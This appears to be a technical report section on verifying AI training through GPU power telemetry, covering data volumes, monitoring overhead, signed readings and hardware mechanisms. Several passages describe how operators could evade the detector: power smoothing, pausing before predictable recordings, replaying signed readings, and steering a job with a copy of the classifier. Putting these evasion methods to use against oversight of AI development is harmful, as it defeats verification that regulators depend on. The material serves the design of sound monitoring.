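The detector looks for a regular cycle, so anything with a similar cycle can trigger it. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that train no model and ran the classifiers from the appendix on them. The loads included a scientific-style computation that repeats like training, a power controller that switches on and off at 0.4 Hz, and inference requests that arrive in regular pulses at 0.9 Hz. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of each load's traces as training. For some loads this was almost inevitable, because the researchers made them by slightly changing the training model. The test shows that such loads would be a problem, but not how common they are in real data centres.

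Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 GPU and found a power cycle between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz that came from the card's own power management whenever its load varied. This cycle should matter less in a large cluster. The controllers of different GPUs don't act in unison, so their combined swing grows with the square root of the number of GPUs, while the swing of a synchronized training run grows in proportion to that number. Going from one GPU to 10,000 would make the training swing 10,000 times as large and the controllers' swing only about 100 times as large.

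An inspector could list the known harmless cycles at each site and ignore alarms at those frequencies, as gravitational-wave researchers do with interference from their instruments. Making the list would require access to the hardware. To set the alarm threshold, the inspector would also need recordings made at the site while no large training runs were under way, because a threshold set on simulated inference may not give a 1% false-alarm rate on real inference.

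### Power smoothing

Data centres have their own reasons to remove the cadence. Regular power swings between 0.1 and 5 Hz can drive oscillations in the grid, according to Fuller's *Emerging Performance Requirements Utility Perspective*, a presentation on the requirements of the American utility Southern Company. The company caps such swings at 10 megawatts, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. A training run that drew 150 megawatts and whose power fell by 30% in each iteration would swing by 45 megawatts and probably exceed the cap. The cap applies to every frequency the detector searches.

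Partial smoothing may leave enough of the cadence to detect. When Kimpson and colleagues raised the power of the communication phase towards that of the computation phase, the detector still identified every run at the settings they tested. But they didn't simulate a battery large enough to flatten the load completely, and they acknowledge that such a battery would leave no cadence to detect on the grid side.

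*EasyRider* describes a battery and filter that come close to this. They sit between a rack and the rest of the building's power system. The battery charges when the GPUs use less power and discharges when they use more. In tests of a 10-kilowatt prototype, the rack's power dropped by 80% within milliseconds, while the power drawn from the supply changed gradually over tens of seconds. A 20 Hz meter at the building's input would record the smoothed power accurately but miss the cadence.

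The inspector could move the meter to the cable between the battery and the GPUs, where the power still swings. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a meter on the battery would also work, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training run. But if every rack has its own battery, the inspector needs a meter for each rack instead of one for the building.

Software smoothing leaves no such place for a meter, because it changes the power drawn by the GPU itself. Ardestani and colleagues ran useless calculations whenever a GPU would otherwise have been waiting. These could draw nearly 800 watts per GPU, slowed training by less than 3%, and removed the visible power pulses of a large training job. If the researchers checked this with the site's ordinary rack readings, which average over a second, a smaller swing near 1 Hz could have remained undetected.

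Other companies have adopted similar methods. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that raises power use when it dips and backs off when it peaks. Oracle tried the software on real training jobs. NVIDIA has built controls into the GB200 that limit how quickly power use changes and keep power use above a chosen minimum.

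## Bandwidth and storage for monitoring every chip

One power meter at a data centre's input produces very little data. At 20 four-byte readings a second, it fills 6.9 megabytes (MB) a day, however many chips the building holds. Sensors on every chip give an inspector more to work with, but the amount of data then grows with the number of chips. For each chip,

bytes per second = signals × bytes per reading × readings per second.

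The table applies this formula to the kinds of records classifiers have used. All figures are calculated before adding timestamps and identifiers or applying compression. They assume four bytes for each built-in signal and two for each sample from a current probe. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes (TB).

| Record | One GPU, per second | One GPU, per day | One GPU, per year | 100,000 GPUs, per second | 100,000 GPUs, per year |
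|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine signals, one-minute means | 0.6 bytes | 52 kB | 19 MB | 60 kB | 1.9 TB |
| Nine signals at 1 Hz | 36 bytes | 3.1 MB | 1.1 GB | 3.6 MB | 114 TB |
| Seven signals at 9 Hz | 252 bytes | 22 MB | 7.9 GB | 25 MB | 795 TB |
| Current, 38,000 samples a second | 76 kB | 6.6 GB | 2.4 TB | 7.6 GB | 240 PB |
| Current, 200,000 samples a second | 400 kB | 35 GB | 12.6 TB | 40 GB | 1,260 PB |
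| Current, 10 million samples a second | 20 MB | 1.7 TB | 631 TB | 2 TB | 63,000 PB |

Records from the built-in sensors are small. Sampled at 1 Hz, 100,000 GPUs produce 29 megabits of data a second, which a home broadband connection could carry. Five 24 TB hard drives would hold a year of readings.

Even at 38,000 samples a second, one current probe produces about 2,100 times as much data as nine built-in signals at 1 Hz, and 100,000 probes would produce 657 TB a day. At ten million samples a second, they would produce the same amount in under six minutes. In the decimation test on the H200, that much extra data improved accuracy by only two percentage points.

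Timestamps and identifiers can take more space than the readings. *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* (Netti, Guillen and colleagues, 2019) describes DCDB, a monitoring system for supercomputers that stores each reading with its time and a 16-byte sensor identifier. If a system wrote these out in full, with eight bytes for the time, a four-byte reading would take 28 bytes, and the nine signals would take 252 bytes a second instead of 36. Putting all nine readings under one time and one identifier would reduce this to 60 bytes a second.

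### What Summit and Perlmutter record

Summit's operators kept a year of one-second readings from every node. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) reports that each of the machine's 4,626 nodes supplied about 100 power and temperature readings a second, or about 460,000 in total. At four bytes per reading, that is 1.8 MB a second, or 58 TB a year.

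The paper gives two figures for the compressed data, a stream of 1 MB a second and 8.5 TB on disk for the year. These don't match, because a steady 1 MB a second would fill 31.5 TB in a year. The appendix describes the 8.5 TB archive as 399 daily files, running from late December 2019 to the end of January 2021, so the archive grew by about 21 GB a day, or 0.25 MB a second.

The two figures probably differ because Shin and colleagues compressed the data at several points on its way to the archive. The 1 MB a second is most likely the rate in transit, before the final compression. The archive uses a file format that stores all the values of one signal together. Slow signals such as temperature compress well in this format because long runs of their values are nearly the same. An operator copying this system could plan for about 1 MB a second on the network and a quarter of that on the disks.

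The archive has 134 billion rows, roughly one per node per second, so each reading takes about 0.6 bytes instead of four. If GPU telemetry compressed equally well, the 114 TB a year for 100,000 GPUs would shrink to about 18 TB. The saving might be smaller, because many of Summit's readings were temperatures, which change much less from one second to the next than a training job's power does.

Shin and colleagues also made ten-second summaries, which took 5.5 TB, about two thirds as much as the one-second archive. The saving was limited because each summary still holds five numbers (a count, minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation) for every ten readings. Means and standard deviations also tend to have more decimal places than the original readings, which makes them harder to compress.

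Combining nodes saved far more space. A ten-second power record for each job, summed across its nodes, took 49 GB, and one for the whole machine took 1.5 GB. Making the per-job record requires a trustworthy list of which nodes ran which job, so an outside inspector may have to keep the larger per-node record.

Summit's records also have timing errors that more storage wouldn't fix. The system timestamped readings when they arrived, on average 2.5 seconds after the measurement and sometimes five. If the delay differs between nodes, summing their readings would blur any shared cycle of a few seconds.

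Perlmutter's GPU records are smaller still. Cankur and colleagues used 14 counters, which the system reads every ten seconds. One counter records the total energy used since the driver last started, in millijoules. It needs eight bytes because a four-byte counter would overflow after three hours at 400 watts. With four bytes for each of the others, the 14 values take 60 bytes, or 6 bytes a second for each GPU. Perlmutter has 7,168 GPUs, so if all of them reported continuously, the month of data in the study would have filled about 115 GB before compression.

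### How much monitoring slows a job

Collecting the data can cost more than storing it. If monitoring slows every job on 100,000 GPUs by 1%, the owner loses the work of 1,000 GPUs.

Netti and colleagues measured this slowdown for DCDB, whose collecting program runs on the same processors as the users' jobs. They ran each benchmark ten times with monitoring and ten times without, then calculated

overhead = (time with monitoring − time without) / time without,

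using the median times. With one reading of each signal per second, a benchmark that solves linear equations ran 0.69% slower on a computer with 750 signals, 1.77% slower on one with 2,477, and 4.14% slower on one with 3,176. The last had a processor with many slow cores, which made the collecting program's work more noticeable.

They also tested four programs that run across many computers. Three slowed by no more than 3%. The fourth, AMG, slowed more as they added computers, reaching 9% at 1,024. AMG exchanges many small messages and often has to wait for all its parts to catch up, so a brief delay on one computer can hold up the rest.

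To find the cause of AMG's slowdown, Netti and colleagues replaced the real sensors with a program that generated the same number of artificial readings. Most of the slowdown remained, so it came mainly from sending the data rather than reading the sensors. At four bytes each, 2,477 readings a second make only about 10 kB, so the timing of the messages probably caused the slowdown. AMG ran best when the monitor saved up its readings and sent them twice a minute, whereas the other three programs ran better with a continuous stream.

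A separate network avoids this interference. On SuperMUC-NG, a supercomputer near Munich, DCDB collects data every ten seconds and sends it over an Ethernet connection reserved for telemetry, according to *Operational Data Analytics in Practice* (2021). On Summit, the sensors were also read by separate hardware, a small management computer on each node with its own network. Shin and colleagues report no effect on users' jobs.

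Sampling nine signals once a second on each of a computer's eight GPUs produces only 72 readings a second. In tests with artificial readings, Netti and colleagues found that overhead stayed below 1% for up to 1,000 signals, even when they sampled each signal several times a second. Those tests didn't include the overhead of reading a GPU's sensors, but Rahman and Tajdari report that polling NVML once a second causes no measurable slowdown.

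The receiving end needs little hardware either. DCDB's receiving program used about nine processor cores to handle 500,000 readings a second. If core use grows in proportion to the reading rate, handling the 900,000 readings a second from 100,000 GPUs would take about 16 cores, not counting the database.

Detailed profiling slows jobs down far more. NVIDIA's Nsight Compute records hardware counters for each kernel, and Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. Programmers accept this when studying a few kernels, but nobody could run a data centre that way. An inspector could at most profile short extracts of a job.

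### Sending less

Compression is the safest way to reduce the data, because the inspector can recover every reading. Chips could also send a value only when it changes, as Summit's management computers do. Memory use and clock frequency can stay constant for minutes, so this could greatly reduce the data sent. But when no messages arrive, the inspector can't tell whether the value stayed the same or someone blocked them. Sending a short numbered message at regular intervals would solve this and add little data.

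Summaries discard information, and some don't save space. Rahman and Tajdari's 166 features take 664 bytes per window at four bytes each. With a new window every 15 seconds, the features take 44 bytes a second, compared with 36 for the raw readings. The table shows how the features' data rate changes with the time between windows.

| New window every | Features, bytes per second | Compared with raw 1 Hz readings |
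|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 133 | 3.7 times as much |
| 15 s | 44 | 23% more |
| 30 s | 22 | 39% less |
| 60 s | 11 | 69% less |

The features take less space than the readings only when windows start more than about 18 seconds apart. A smaller set, such as the 28 covariance entries from the SuperCloud study, would take less space. Those entries would need 112 bytes a minute instead of about 15,000.

Storing only features also prevents an inspector from applying new methods to old jobs if those methods need different features. While improving their classifier against disguised training, Rahman and Tajdari added the correlation between power and memory use, cumulative energy, and measures of how memory use settles. An inspector would need the raw readings to calculate these for last year's jobs.

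Probes that measure electrical current produce so much data that it almost has to be summarized near the sensor. *DiG* (2018), which describes a power-monitoring system for data centres, lists earlier custom meters that sent every measurement to a central unit, including one that took up to 500,000 readings a second. At that rate and two bytes a reading, 1,000 meters would send 1 GB a second.

A small computer beside each sensor can process the readings before sending them on. In *Online Anomaly Detection in HPC Systems* (2019), each of a supercomputer's 45 nodes has a low-cost board that can sample power 50,000 times a second and also runs the monitoring script. Kimpson's monitor for the H200 could work similarly. Its 25 or so features, calculated once a second, would take 100 bytes a second, or 1/4,000 as much as the raw measurements of current.

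The board could also run the classifier and send only its result. Sending a one-byte result every 15 seconds takes 5.8 kB a day per GPU, or about 210 GB a year for 100,000 GPUs. But the inspector then has to trust the classifier without seeing its evidence, and the operator has physical access to the device that contains it. Rahman and Tajdari tested what happens when someone disguising a training job can study the classifier. One tactic was to monitor the job with a copy of the classifier and switch to other work whenever the job began to look suspicious. Such tactics evaded detection up to 94% of the time until Rahman and Tajdari retrained the classifier on examples of them. Keeping the classifier at the inspector's end makes it harder to copy, but requires sending 3.1 MB a day per GPU.

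An inspector could also record at a high rate for a few seconds at a time. A five-second recording at ten million samples a second takes 100 MB, so one an hour would take 2.4 GB a day, compared with 1.7 TB for continuous recording. At 38,000 samples a second, the same hourly recordings would take 9.1 MB a day, about three times as much as the nine built-in signals at 1 Hz.

The timing of these recordings must be hard to predict. If they were made every hour on the hour, an operator could pause training for five seconds each time and lose only 0.14% of its computing time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring either at random times or so often that slowing down before each measurement would be impractical.

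Short recordings made at random times are good at finding long training runs but often miss brief ones. If recordings average one an hour, the chance that none starts during t hours of training is e^(−t). That is 94% for a four-minute run, 5% for a three-hour run, and almost zero for a day-long run. A recording that starts during training may still miss the optimizer update. But even if each recording has only a 48% chance of containing a complete update, as in the earlier example with ten-second iterations, the chance that ten recordings all miss is about 0.1%.

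### Signing the readings

An inspector who receives telemetry over a network needs to know that nobody changed it on the way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chip could prove this with a digital signature. The chip generates a pair of keys, shares the public key in advance, and signs each message with the private key, which it keeps secret. The inspector checks the signature with the public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the message.

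Common signature schemes such as Ed25519 produce 64-byte signatures, which are larger than the 36 bytes of readings a GPU produces each second. The extra traffic depends on how many readings share a signature.

| One signature for every | Readings | With signature | Extra traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 36 bytes | 100 bytes | 178% |
| 15 seconds | 540 bytes | 604 bytes | 12% |
| 1 minute | 2,160 bytes | 2,224 bytes | 3% |
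| 1 hour | 129,600 bytes | 129,664 bytes | 0.05% |

Signing every second nearly triples the traffic, and an inspector watching 100,000 GPUs would have to check 100,000 signatures a second. Signing once a minute cuts that to about 1,700 a second, but the inspector can't verify any of the readings until the minute is over. A classifier that needs only five seconds of data would then have to wait up to a minute for verified readings. The chip also has to protect the unsigned readings while it collects them, though one minute's worth is only about 2 kB.

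A valid signature doesn't prove that a reading is new. An operator could record a GPU doing permitted work, then resend the same signed messages while the GPU trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari propose tying each message to a nonce, a previously unused random number. If the inspector sends a new nonce every minute and the chip includes it in the signed data, old messages will fail verification. A 16-byte nonce would add less than 1% to the minute's traffic.

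A signature also doesn't prove that the reading was true. If someone alters the sensor or the software that reads it, the chip will sign a false value. Rahman and Tajdari therefore also require that the monitoring program get its values through a path the operator can't tamper with, and that the chip check at start-up that nobody has replaced the program, for example with one that labels everything as inference. Their 98.2% accuracy depends on the readings being genuine.

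### What hardware-enabled mechanisms would record

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that lets an outside party verify or limit how the chip is used. Proposed mechanisms differ widely in how much data they need because they are meant to answer different questions.

Measuring the total amount of computation takes the least data. O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that count arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use, and data moved to memory or off the chip. Today's GPUs have counters for many of these, but users can reset them, which a secure meter must prevent. Because the counts only go up, an inspector can read them rarely without missing any computation. Reading five eight-byte counters once an hour produces 960 bytes a day per GPU, or about 35 GB a year for 100,000 GPUs.

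The counters must also survive a loss of power, or the owner could erase them by switching the chip off. Flash memory keeps its contents without power but wears out with rewriting. A cell rated for 100,000 rewrites would last 28 hours if the chip saved to it every second, and 11 years if it saved every hour. O'Gara and colleagues suggest hourly saves, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for one final save when the power fails.

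The total number of operations doesn't show what the computation was for, since training and inference can have the same total. O'Gara and colleagues treat workload classification as a separate task that needs more detailed measurements, such as measurements of how the chips in a cluster communicate.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training with almost no telemetry. The chip pauses at random moments, on average once every ten days, and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also calculates a hash of the weights, a short code that in practice only those weights could produce. The hash stays in protected memory on the chip or goes to the inspector's server. The inspector can later ask the owner for the weights, check them against the hash, and require evidence of how the owner trained them.

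With a 32-byte hash, the inspector's record would grow by about 1.2 kB per chip each year. The owner would have to store far more. If each chip holds a billion two-byte weights, every snapshot takes 2 GB, and 100,000 chips would save about 20 TB a day.

The pauses could also slow training, since all the chips in a training run may have to wait for the one taking a snapshot. With 10,000 chips, a chip would pause somewhere in the run every 86 seconds on average. If each pause lasted a second and stopped the whole run, training would slow by about 1%. With 100,000 chips, it would slow by about 12%.

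Inspectors would also visit or collect a sample of the chips, to read their logs and look for tampering. Suppose a training run uses a share q of an owner's chips for T days, and each chip takes an average of f snapshots a day. The chance that a randomly chosen chip contains a snapshot from the run is

q × (1 − e^(−fT)).

With 0.1 snapshots a day, 95% of the chips in a 30-day run would have at least one. If the run used 3,800 of the owner's 100,000 chips, one random inspection would have a 3.6% chance of finding it, and 63 inspections would have a 90% chance. Repeating the 63 inspections every 30 days would take about 770 inspections a year. A ten-day run on the same number of chips would be harder to find, because only 63% of its chips would have a snapshot.

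*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* acknowledges that a chip cannot easily detect whether it is training a neural network or doing work that should be exempt, such as climate modelling. The paper says some chips must go without the logging software until someone finds a reliable method. A telemetry classifier could help by identifying which exempt chips appear to be training neural networks and should be inspected more closely.

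Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify an international agreement on AI: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want several of these to operate together, so that the agreement is still checked if one fails.

The power meters in this scheme would help account for each chip's time. An inspector counts the hours the chips were active, then checks whether the owner's declared work would have taken that long. Recording whether a chip was active takes one bit per minute, or 180 bytes a day. A stricter version compares the power pattern over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. This requires sampling fast enough to show the pattern, and Baker and colleagues warn that an owner might find a way to imitate the pattern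 while using fewer chip-hours.

### Secure hardware and privacy

At 1 Hz, moving and storing telemetry costs too little to affect the choice between these proposals. The hardware costs much more. Parts for each of van der Vlugt and colleagues' power probes cost up to €100, so 100,000 probes would cost up to €10 million, excluding installation.

Using fewer meters costs less but gives less precise measurements. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, while measuring each chip precisely might require redesigned servers with a sensor between every chip and its power supply. With only a few meters, the inspector has to estimate how much of the power went to cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment.

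Sensors built into the chip need no extra devices, but their security is hard to guarantee. Baker and colleagues note that researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips. External sensors can go onto chips already in use, and an inspector can replace a faulty sensor without replacing the chip.

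Protection against tampering can disrupt work. O'Gara and colleagues discuss enclosures that erase a chip's keys or disable the chip when they detect an intrusion. If each enclosure gave one false alarm in ten years, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day.

Privacy is a stronger reason than storage to collect less data. Power, temperature and utilization readings contain no model weights or training data, which Rahman and Tajdari count as an advantage of their method. But faster measurements can reveal more. Their paper cites earlier work that recovered a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A company might accept one reading a second but refuse a probe that takes millions, even if the inspector could store the data.

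O'Gara and colleagues warn that leaks could also intensify competition between AI developers, since a company that learned of a rival's breakthrough might speed up its own work. They recommend that monitoring cover only the most powerful hardware and that owners know exactly what information leaves their chips.

The full record could stay at the data centre. Baker and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read monitoring devices on site under the facility owner's supervision. A year of 1 Hz readings from one GPU takes 1.1 GB, so even a cheap memory card could hold it until an inspector arrived. The inspector would learn of a violation later than with a live connection, but no telemetry would have to leave the site.

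O'Gara and colleagues also describe chips that enforce the rules themselves by blocking forbidden work, which would need to send little or no data. This would be risky with current telemetry classifiers, since Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would raise about 88 false alarms a day on a GPU that never trains. An inspector can compare those alarms with other evidence before acting, but a chip that stopped at each one would interrupt legitimate work every 16 minutes on average.
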